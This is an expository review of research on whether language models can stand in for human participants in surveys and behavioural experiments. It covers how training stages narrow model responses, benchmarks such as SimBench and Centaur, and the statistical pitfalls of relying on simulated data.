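Across many tasks, models vary less and behave better than people. These errors are more consistent than those caused by memorised results or small changes of wording, which can push a simulation in any direction. The tendencies could come from the original training on text, from instruction tuning, or from later training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Some developers release the same model at several stages of training, so researchers can compare its behaviour before and after a given stage. Such comparisons are good evidence that the stage changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence of why.

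### What each stage rewards

Errors could start in the base model, since its training text records more of what people say than of what they do. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that models predicted opinions and self-descriptions better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. But the moral dilemmas were hypothetical, so those answers also recorded what people say, and questions about choices may be harder to predict. The training text is therefore only a plausible explanation.

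Training on text penalises a model for giving a low probability to anything people actually wrote, so the model has to keep uncommon responses possible. Instruction tuning instead rewards the answers that raters prefer. In a common version, developers maximise this reward while limiting how far the model moves from the base model. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the ideal end point of such training:

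$$\pi^*(x)\propto \pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability of answer x in the base model, $r(x)$ is its reward, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model. Suppose a base model correctly predicts that 40% of people cooperate in a game. If cooperating earns one more point of reward than defecting and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of cooperating by e², or about 7.4. The tuned model then cooperates 83% of the time, so it is more cooperative than people and its choices vary less. The formula shows how one process could cause both errors, but not that raters' preferences have this effect in any particular game.

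Narrowing can also start before the model learns from preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two lines of models as they learned first from example answers and then from preferences between answers. The line trained to reason lost most of its variety at the first stage, while the line trained to answer directly lost most at the second. Later reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, restored some variety of meaning in the reasoning line on most tasks. The tasks included summarising and coding, so the study shows that the models' text became less varied, but not that they simulated people less faithfully.

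### SimBench

SimBench, which Hu and colleagues published in October 2025, is the broadest test of how instruction tuning affects fidelity. Its 20 datasets include opinion surveys, personality tests, gambles, moral dilemmas, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. Each prompt describes a group, such as US-based workers on a crowdsourcing site, and the model predicts what share of the group chose each option.

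If P is the human distribution, Q the model's prediction and U an even split across the options, the score is

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. Suppose people split 80/20 and the model predicts 65/35. The prediction is 0.15 away from the human answers and an even split is 0.30 away, so the model has closed half the gap and scores 50. A prediction of 95/5 would also score 50, and one of 20/80 would score −100. (The benchmark actually divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula fails when people split evenly.)

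The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 out of 100. Its predictions differed from the human answers by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.35 for predicting an even split. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were worse than assuming that people choose at random.

Larger models generally scored higher, especially after instruction tuning. The Qwen2.5 family shows both trends.

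| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8.84 | −12.04 |
| 7 billion | 8.75 | 6.36 |
| 14 billion | 11.92 | 20.75 |
| 32 billion | 12.27 | 23.76 |
| 72 billion | 13.34 | 27.61 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in model size adds a roughly constant number of points. Some models were exceptions, including the tuned Gemma 3 models, where the 27-billion-parameter version did no better than the 12-billion one. On other tasks, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. GPT-4.1 came third on SimBench, but in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) it scored lowest of all the models, at 50.36, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 60.96.

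Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve scores. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its score from 40.80 to 39.46, while increasing o4-mini's reasoning effort raised its score from 27.77 to 28.99. Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its score by 1.4 points. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match the rules of thumb people use, but they didn't test this explanation.

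SimBench covers only single questions and models from 2025 or earlier. Ye and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. These models often predicted the direction of an experimental effect correctly (33 of 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 35 of 42 for Claude Opus 5.5), but their answers still varied too little.

### Opposing effects of instruction tuning

Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their tuned versions and sorted the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as normalised entropy. Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed, but the benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew. It disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning made predictions worse. On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning helped only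 when at least three-quarters of people gave the same answer.

Hu and colleagues then used two regressions to separate the effect of tuning on the score through entropy from its other effects. The first estimated how much tuning reduced the entropy of a model's predictions, and the second estimated how the score depended on tuning and entropy together. The reduction in entropy lowered the tuned models' scores by 1.74 points. With entropy held constant, tuning raised scores by 6.46 points, which Hu and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. The net gain was therefore 4.72 points.

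The estimate of 6.46 is less certain than the overall pattern because it includes everything that tuning changed apart from entropy, as well as the switch from reading probabilities to asking for percentages. When the researchers read the tuned models' answers from probabilities instead, the models' scores fell sharply, often far below zero, so much of the benefit may come from the ability to state percentages for a group.

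### Describing people and choosing as they do

Instruction tuning seems to leave a model's knowledge of a distribution largely intact while making its individual answers less varied. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to produce answers in given proportions. When the tuned Llama-3.1-8B wrote a list of 20 answers at once, the list came within 0.10 of the target, in total variation distance, on all five tasks. When the researchers applied the changes from instruction tuning to Qwen2.5 at increasing strengths, the average distance between its samples and the target rose from 0.198 with no tuning to 0.519 at the greatest strength. This is the most direct experimental evidence that tuning causes narrowing, though the targets were not records of human behaviour.

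*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of post-training on Psych-201, a dataset of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. A model is given the transcript of a session up to each response, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the person did. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability was 80% and 2.30 if it was 10%.

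Base models predicted human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. The gap was larger in newer Qwen models, rising from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models also improved. Adding personal details such as age, education and questionnaire scores made almost no difference to the predictions of either kind of model.

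Binz and colleagues found that models picked people's actual responses less often after further training. Reduced variety can't fully explain this drop, because a model that only became more certain would still favour the same answer and so pick people's responses at least as often as before. The finding suggests that training also changed which answer the models favoured. The drop was largest in experiments on reasoning and language. The researchers propose that training replaces human errors with correct answers, which is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

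SimBench and Psych-201 measure different abilities, which may be why their results seem to conflict on whether tuning helps. In SimBench, tuned models state what percentage of a group would give each answer, while Psych-201 scores the probability that a model assigns to one person's next response.

Whether tuning makes a model worse at predicting people also depends on the task. Shapira and colleagues compared how well 120 base models and their tuned versions predicted 10,050 decisions people made in repeated games of bargaining, negotiation, persuasion and cooperation. After they excluded pairs that gave unusable or very poor predictions, the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Giving both models identical prompts reduced this advantage, but the base models still did better about five times as often as the tuned ones. The tuned models, however, did better in 57 of 71 comparisons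 on one-shot games and 62 of 90 on lotteries. They also did better slightly more often in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but the base models did better far more often from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves models' predictions towards how people should act. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. In repeated games, people retaliate and bluff, and raters may have taught the models not to do so during tuning. The comparison between base and tuned models is solid, but the raters' role is inferred. Base models may also be better at continuing a pattern, such as a player's habit of rejecting low offers, which would also help only when there are earlier rounds to learn from.

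### Too accurate and too virtuous

Aher and colleagues found an early case of excess accuracy when they simulated people answering ten general-knowledge questions. Real answers to such questions vary widely, although the middle of a large group's guesses is often close to the truth. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants answered every question exactly right, including one about the melting point of aluminium. Earlier models did this much less. In another example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which a five-year-old calculates that driving to the moon at 60 miles per hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

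Aher and colleagues suggested that training for truthfulness made some models answer knowledge questions better than the people they simulated, but the models differed in other ways too. The problem persisted in the digital twins built with GPT-4.1 in 2025.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) found that models also present themselves favourably. They gave eight models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. When GPT-4 received 20 questions at once instead of one, its scores moved towards the more admired end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score, for example, fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale.

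Recognising the test seems to contribute to the models' shift towards flattering answers. From five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. A tendency to agree with statements explained part of the shift, because reversing the wording of every item roughly halved it. Salecha and colleagues didn't test whether instruction tuning was responsible. People also flatter themselves in questionnaires, and the study measured how far the models' answers moved, not how much they differed from those of people who took the same test.

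SimBench offers newer, less direct evidence. On questions about manipulative personality traits and belief in conspiracies, even the top models often predicted people's answers less accurately than a guess that split them evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages such views. But the models also did badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, which has little to do with morality, and GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about authoritarian attitudes. Tuned models also don't always come across as too pleasant. In the simulated jersey disputes, they wrote angrier messages than people did.

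Models may sometimes seem agreeable because their sentences are uniform. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that tuned models repeated the previous speaker's sentence structure more than people did, which can look like attentiveness. However, their sentences were also more similar to unrelated ones, so the models may simply have used a narrower range of structures.

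### Training to reason

Training to reason makes models less human-like on tasks where people depart from the best answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as a 70% chance of $100 or a safer, smaller prize. The choices of the leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or more with those of a player who always maximises the average payoff. The figure was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Neither kind of model was close to people, and the highest correlation between a leading model's choices and the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

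Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training makes models behave more like payoff-maximisers. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B chose much more like a payoff-maximiser than the ordinary tuned version did, and somewhat less like people. Olmo-3-7B was a partial exception, since its reasoning version was slightly more human-like. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which probably exaggerated how far people depart from maximising.

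Reasoning models were more human-like than conversational models in how they responded to changes in presentation. Swapping the order of the gambles, or describing them as losses instead of gains, changed conversational models' choices far more than people's. Reasoning models' choices were nearly as consistent as people's, or more so. A researcher who needs simulated participants to ignore these irrelevant changes might therefore prefer a reasoning model, even though its attitude to risk is less human.

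Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, found that extended reasoning made models behave more like people. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player tests buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the unusual one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, close to the 67.8% a perfect player would achieve. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 used the evidence poorly. After 15 rounds, the button it named had on average a 52% chance of being the right one, compared with 80% when it used extended reasoning. Reasoning helped models much less in choosing which button to test next, and people still did this better.

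These results are compatible if reasoning mainly moves models towards the correct answer. People were near that answer in the button game but far from it in the gambles, so the same improvement made models more like people in the first task and less like them in the second. This explanation remains an inference, because no experiment has yet varied how far people are from the correct answer within a single task. It also doesn't explain some results, such as those of the punishment experiment, where the two reasoning models punished unfair splits far more often than people did, although punishing earned them nothing.

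Whether reasoning helps also depends on what the model reasons about. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) removed individual steps from models' reasoning in simulated business decisions. Reasoning brought the simulations closer to human behaviour when the steps together reproduced how people decide, and moved them further from it when the steps focused too much on finding the optimum. In *OmniSimulator* (2026), turning on Qwen3 models' reasoning mode brought little or no consistent improvement in simulating users, and the models often gave generic justifications for their predictions.

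*Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) used people's stated reasons, such as doubt that plant-based ingredients would protect them well enough, to predict whether they would buy a product. These real reasons produced the best predictions, while reasons that language models made up for the same people often made the predictions worse.

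## Ways to bring simulations closer to human data

Researchers can bring simulations closer to human data by describing the experiment more fully, telling the model how to reason, showing it examples of human play, or training it on human responses. They can also leave the simulated participants unchanged and correct the estimates afterwards. Any of these methods can improve the match in the experiment at hand, but improvements that carry over to new people, new games and longer interactions are harder to achieve.

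### Describing the experiment

Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, start from what an ordinary prompt leaves out. A participant's behaviour, Y, depends on the question, Q, on how they understand the situation, C, and on how they reason about it, N. If the prompt contains only Q, the model fills in the rest from its training:

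$$C\sim P(C\mid Q),\qquad N\sim P(N\mid Q,C),\qquad Y\sim f(Q,C,N)$$

Kong and colleagues call supplying C "context formation" and supplying N "context navigation". They tested both on three published experiments, mainly with GPT-4o.

In one experiment, 1,000 people said whether they would buy everyday products at prices from zero to twice the usual level, and they were less willing to buy as prices rose. GPT-4o, however, also avoided free products, because it treated a price of zero as a likely error. When the prompt explained that the study varied prices systematically, the model's purchase rate fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. Instructions on how to reason brought no clear further improvement.

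Those instructions mattered more when participants had to learn from each other's choices. In a queueing game, four participants decide in turn whether to buy a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each purchase makes the next buyer wait longer, and each unit of waiting costs $1. In one condition, about half the participants know the product's value, so a queue suggests that the product is valuable and an empty queue suggests that it is worthless. In the other, nobody knows the value, so the queue carries no information about it.

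With ordinary instructions, GPT-4o did not use the queue as a clue to the product's value. It valued the product at its average of $1.75, subtracted the cost of waiting, and bought only when the wait was one unit. Describing both conditions in the prompt made it less likely to buy when some buyers were informed, but it still never bought when the wait was longer. It began to infer the product's value from the queue only when the prompt also told it to "consider what the observable cue suggests" and update its belief.

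With both additions, all four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1) reproduced the main findings of all three experiments. But Kong and colleagues count any significant effect in the right direction as a success, and the effect sizes matched less well. In the units of their regression, the presence of informed buyers lowered purchases from an empty queue by 0.42 for GPT-4o and by 0.84 to 1.14 in three human samples. It also weakened the deterrent effect of waiting by 1.60 for GPT-4o and by 0.22 to 0.85 in the human samples.

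A bigger weakness is that the reasoning instructions come from the original researchers' explanations of their results. Telling a model to treat the queue as a clue is close to telling it the hypothesis. In the third experiment, on crowdfunding, GPT-4o produced the opposite of the human result until the prompt told it to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, and compare expected payoffs. People seldom do such calculations explicitly, so the model may have matched the human result by a different process.

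Kong and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain their results, because the same model failed with ordinary instructions. But a full description of the conditions could also make a study easier to recognise. For new experiments, they recommend developing the reasoning instructions from pilot studies, for example by asking people to think aloud, though their tests cover only experiments with known results.

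### Instructions from behavioural theory

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, choose prompts on one game and test them on others, to avoid prompts that fit only the first. The prompt "You randomly offer between $6 and $9" might match human offers in a $20 dictator game but makes no sense in a $5 one, while "You are self-interested but fair" could work in both.

Their method starts with a set of prompts based on a theory of behaviour. They then find the mixture of prompts that best fits human choices in one game:

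$$Q(a)=\sum_j w_j\,P(a\mid \text{prompt}_j)$$

Here Q(a) is the predicted share of people who make choice a, and $w_j$ is the share of simulated participants who receive prompt j. The researchers check the mixture against human data from a related game before using it to predict behaviour in a new one.

A test of the method used GPT-4o in the 11-20 game, in which GPT-4 had nearly always requested 19. The prompts described different depths of strategic reasoning, and the best mixture of them closely matched the original players' requests. Prompts based on historical figures or Myers-Briggs personality types could sometimes also match people in one version of the game but failed in others. In four new games with smaller ranges of numbers, the mixture of strategic-reasoning prompts cut the prediction error by 53% to 73% compared with GPT-4o without these prompts.

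Manning and Horton then defined 883,320 games that varied the available numbers, the bonus and the way players earn money. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. In the average game, simulated participants built months earlier assigned 1.54 times as much probability to people's choices as ordinary GPT-4o did. The ratio was 1.38 against the Nash equilibrium and 1.48 against a standard economic model in which players reason to different depths.

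The sample was random, so the result should hold across the whole set of games, which makes it unusually good evidence that a prompting method transfers. But all the games are variations on one design, and the test covers only people's initial play. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which makes software for such simulations.

The mixture can also counter reduced variance, because different simulated participants get different prompts. It depends on a theory that identifies the relevant types of people. The large experiment averaged only three people per game, so it can't show whether the simulated spread of choices was right in any particular game.

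### Examples of human play

*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) compared simulated participants given no guidance, instructions about risk, or records of real people's play. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each simulated 40 participants, and each simulated participant had a real participant's demographic profile.

In the main task, the participant sells an item in each of 60 auctions. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher, and the item stays unsold if no bid reaches the reserve. People set an average reserve of 27 out of 100 (standard deviation 23), while the models without guidance averaged 16 to 23 (standard deviations 8 to 12). People kept raising their reserve prices as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, while the models' prices levelled off between 20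 and 26.

Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, but telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests that they were already cautious. Under both instructions, their prices remained less varied than people's.

For the last level of guidance, the researchers gave the model a person's first 30 rounds and had it play the other 30. They compared its prices with that person's later prices using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

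$$D=\max_x\lvert F_{\text{model}}(x)-F_{\text{human}}(x)\rvert$$

The distance was 0.62 without guidance, 0.31 when the prompt told the model to imitate the person, and about 0.40 when it told the model to use the history but aim for profit. Two samples of 30 prices from the same distribution can differ by about 0.2 on average through chance alone, so 0.31 is a closer match than it looks.

The variety of the models' prices improved less. Feng and colleagues measured it with entropy, which is 2 bits for a player who uses four prices equally often and 4 bits for one who uses sixteen equally often. About three-quarters of people scored above 2 bits, and some scored above 4. Without guidance, the models rarely exceeded 1.2 bits. Imitation roughly doubled their variety.

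A second task, in which participants ordered newspapers for 30 rounds before knowing demand, gave similar results. Without guidance, the models ordered close to the most profitable quantity every time, while people's orders varied much more. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models varied too little from round to round under every kind of guidance.

The imitation test covers the same people in the same game, so it doesn't show that examples from one game help in another. It also needs a simple baseline, such as drawing at random from each person's first 30 prices, which would preserve most of their variety without a language model.

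### Training on social science experiments

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 US experiments. The models learn to predict a person's answer to a question from their demographic details and the experimental condition they were in. The researchers call the trained models Socrates.

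They trained on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the accuracy for individuals. This accuracy is 100% minus the average error, where the error is a percentage of the answer scale.

| Source of answers | Distance from human distributions | Accuracy for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 | 61.2% |
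| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.205 | 72.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning before answering | 0.166 | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.174 | 72.9% |
| Socrates (Qwen2.5-14B) | 0.151 | 69.5% |
| Resampled human answers | 0.125 | – |

Socrates closed about two-thirds of the gap between a uniform guess and resampled human answers. But asking the untrained Qwen to reason before answering achieved about 70% of that improvement.

Accuracy for individuals fell, as one would expect when answers become as varied as people's but aren't matched to the right people. Training the model to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's raised accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181. Fine-tuning in BehaviorBench also helped much more with groups than with individuals.

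The training transferred better within familiar experiments. After Llama had trained on three-quarters of the conditions, its distance on the remaining ones fell from 0.219 to as low as 0.063, below the 0.090 for resampled human answers. On new questions in familiar experiments, the distance fell from 0.224 to 0.114. The method is therefore better suited to adding a condition to an existing study than to starting a new line of research. Data from about 10% of the participants gave most of the benefit. All the data are Americans' answers to closed questions, so Kolluri and colleagues could not test other populations or open-ended responses.

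### Centaur

Centaur, which did much better with groups than with individuals in BehaviorBench, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and wrote them out as text to create a dataset called Psych-101. They fine-tuned Llama by adding adjustable parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. During training, the model was scored only on its predictions of human responses, not on the surrounding instructions.

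The tests use the same penalty as the later work on Psych-201, so a lower score means better predictions.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A choice between three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data excluded | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

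Centaur gives new people's choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. The improvement also carried over to six other experiments outside the training data, including some on moral decisions and economic games.

In all these tests, Centaur was given a person's earlier choices before it predicted the next one. A simulated participant has to continue from its own choices, so Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur without human input in a few tasks. In the horizon task, where players choose between two slot machines for either one round or six, it earned an average of 54.1 points per choice, compared with 52.8 for people. In a task that distinguishes two ways of learning from rewards, some runs showed one way, some the other, and some a mixture, as in the human group.

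### Does Centaur work like a person?

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found that Centaur predicted choices well but didn't behave like a human when it ran on its own. In one task, one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. A rule that repeats the last choice predicts most of a person's moves but never adapts to the swap. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed machines. Llama without Centaur's extra training predicted the choices less well but adapted more convincingly. The comparison data in this task came from a learning model, not from people.

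Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur failed to reproduce people's tendency to explore more when they have more rounds left in the horizon task. The original paper reported human-like exploration in the same task, but the two teams used different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement. Centaur also made far more errors than people in a card-sorting task outside the training data, where the sorting rule changes without warning.

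Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best, after removing the instructions or replacing them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. Given only the sequence of past choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the answers instead of understanding the task.

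The test with past choices alone is the most informative, because it shows that Centaur can beat the specialised models with no information about the task. This may be partly because the comparison puts those models at a disadvantage, since researchers normally fit them to each person separately, as Namazova and colleagues point out. The command to answer "J" is weaker evidence. Centaur had to predict a person who had been pressing other keys, so ignoring the command was reasonable. Centaur also did significantly better with the full instructions in every task, so it does use them.

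Other critics object that even perfect predictions would not explain how people think. *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes this argument and adds that Centaur lacks basic human limits. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a *Science* news story republished by Kritik Bakis, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They note that its creators first presented it as a unified model of cognition and toned down the claim on publication.

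Centaur's creators did not respond to questions about Liu and Ding's study before Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, but their paper partly addresses the point about explanation. It treats a unified theory as the next step and uses Centaur to find gaps in simpler theories. In a study of how people choose between products using expert ratings, the team looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly but a simple rule did not. They revised the rule to account for those choices, and it then fitted the data as well as Centaur did while remaining easy to understand.

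A simulated participant doesn't need to think like a person if it reliably behaves like one, so the failures in free-running tasks are more serious for simulation than the lack of a theory. These failures also limit what the BehaviorBench result can show, because a model can match the spread of human choices at one point and still diverge from people as its own choices accumulate.

None of these studies tested open-ended conversation, where there are far more possible choices at each turn than in a slot-machine task or an auction. The closest evidence comes from the game Diplomacy, where training models on human messages changed their negotiating tactics only slightly.

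## When simulated participants can support a scientific claim

A researcher whose simulation matches one human experiment usually wants to use it for another that nobody has run on people. Hullman and colleagues argued in February 2026 that matching the first experiment does not justify this. They distinguish three ways of using simulated participants.

- Researchers can validate first and then simulate. They show that a model matches people in some studies, then rely on simulated data alone in related ones.
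- They can simulate first and then validate, using simulated data only to decide what to test on people.
- They can use statistical calibration, which corrects simulated data with a sample of real human responses so that estimates stay unbiased.

### Why a match may not carry over

Researchers have based broad claims on narrow tests. Xie and colleagues took a match between models and people in trust games as a reason to use models to study human trust in general. Binz and colleagues say Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Others propose simulating elites, small minorities or people in the past. Human data on these groups are scarce, so errors would be hard to detect.

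Hullman and colleagues cite two conditions from Ludwig and colleagues (2025) under which simulated answers can safely replace human ones. The first is that the model's training text contains none of the scenarios the researcher wants to generalise about. Otherwise, memorisation can make the model look more accurate than it will be on new scenarios. Developers of the largest commercial models rarely release their training data, so researchers often cannot check this condition directly. They can instead use a model with open training data, or study events that happened after the training text ends.

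One way to avoid this condition is to test a random sample from a defined set of scenarios, as Manning and Horton did with their games. Any memorised games would make up about the same share of the sample as of the whole set, so they would not distort the estimate of accuracy for that set.

The second condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones leaves the quantity of interest unchanged. Small errors can violate it. Suppose a researcher compares donations by two groups, marked Z = 0 and Z = 1, and ε is the simulated donation minus the real one. The simulated difference between the groups is then

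$$\tilde\beta=\beta+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where β is the true difference. The added term is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. If both groups really donate $50, and the model overestimates one by $2 and underestimates the other by $2, the simulated data show a $4 difference that doesn't exist. With groups of equal size, the average error is zero, so a comparison of overall means would show a perfect match. Adding simulated participants would only make the false difference look more certain.

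The same problem affects experiments, where Z is each participant's condition. It can be serious even when most answers are right. In a test by Egami and colleagues (2024), model-generated labels were 90% accurate, but using them in a regression biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Bisbee (2024), in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, found a similar contrast in ChatGPT's ratings of 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but its answers varied less than people's. Bisbee judged them unreliable for statistical inference.

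### Two large tests of simulated experiments

The best evidence for validating simulated participants first comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between predicted and actual effects at roughly 0.85. The 2024 study also included new scenarios, so memorisation is less likely to explain the correlation than in most comparisons.

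Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) simulated 156 experiments in psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. They found a lower correlation, about 0.5. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Some of those human null results may have been real effects that the original samples were too small to detect, so 83% probably overstates the rate of false findings. The replication rate fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

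Both studies found that models exaggerate effects on average. Correlations don't show this, since doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. The experiments also differ in topic and design, so the gap between the correlations of 0.85 and 0.5 can't be attributed to the models or prompts alone. Hewitt and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model can distinguish large effects from small ones across varied survey experiments. It is weaker evidence that a model can choose among ten versions of one message, whose effects may all be small and similar.

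The human results are uncertain too. Many well-known findings in behavioural science have failed to replicate, and a model that reproduces a false finding hasn't simulated people well. Few of the validation studies that Hullman and colleagues reviewed took this into account.

### Surveys that replicate only themselves

Researchers often repeat a study to see whether its result is reliable. With simulated participants, a result can replicate because the model responds the same way each time, even if people would behave differently. For example, a simulated proposer that always offers 40 would replicate its own result perfectly.

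Jahn, Klinke and colleagues tested this with a survey about plant-based meat alternatives (*Consistently Wrong*, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They repeated the survey in three weekly waves, using ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini to generate 21 simulated datasets, and collected three human samples for comparison. They then checked how consistent the results were across waves.

| Source of answers | Average pass rate for consistency between waves |
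|---|---|
| Respondents generated in a batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A diverse set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was almost as consistent as the human samples. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 for nearly every simulated condition, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than consistency. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable from wave to wave, but relationships between variables were less stable, which is a problem because studies are often about those relationships.

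The Pew Research Center compared synthetic surveys with its own polls in September 2026. Its report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that surveys of digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, especially among some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

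Overusing each group's most common answer could produce both errors. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. If every simulated respondent gives their group's most common answer, support becomes 100% in the first group and 0% in the second, and the gap grows from 15 points to 100. Real simulations are less extreme, but any tendency towards a group's typical answer shifts the results in the same direction.

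Pew's business is human polling, and its policy is not to create synthetic public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). Its findings nevertheless agree with those of academic teams, including Peng and colleagues, whose digital twins were also less accurate for some groups than for others.

### How free choices can manufacture a result

A researcher with five reasonable options each for the model, its settings, the persona details and the way of collecting answers can run 625 versions of the same study. Researchers have similar freedom in human experiments, but each new attempt costs money and takes weeks. With simulated participants, they can run all 625 versions in a day, and readers may see only one.

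Large simulated samples make the problem worse. With 10,000 simulated participants in each of two conditions, any difference above about 0.03 standard deviations is statistically significant. Suppose the true effect is zero, but each version of the simulation slightly shifts the estimate, some upwards and others downwards. Many versions will then show a significant effect in one direction and many in the other, so a researcher could find support for a hypothesis in either direction without inventing data.

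Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, compared 252 combinations of such choices. The combinations differed widely in how well they ranked participants, matched the spread of answers and reproduced the correlations between questionnaires. Those that did well on one measure often did badly on another. A researcher therefore can't justify a setup by calling it generally the most accurate, because it may be accurate only on the measure someone chose to report.

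The survey company Verasight, which sells human samples, added GPT-5, step-by-step reasoning and more information about respondents to its simulations. According to its *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, these changes did not reliably improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. One estimate of attitudes to immigration was off by 11.3 percentage points.

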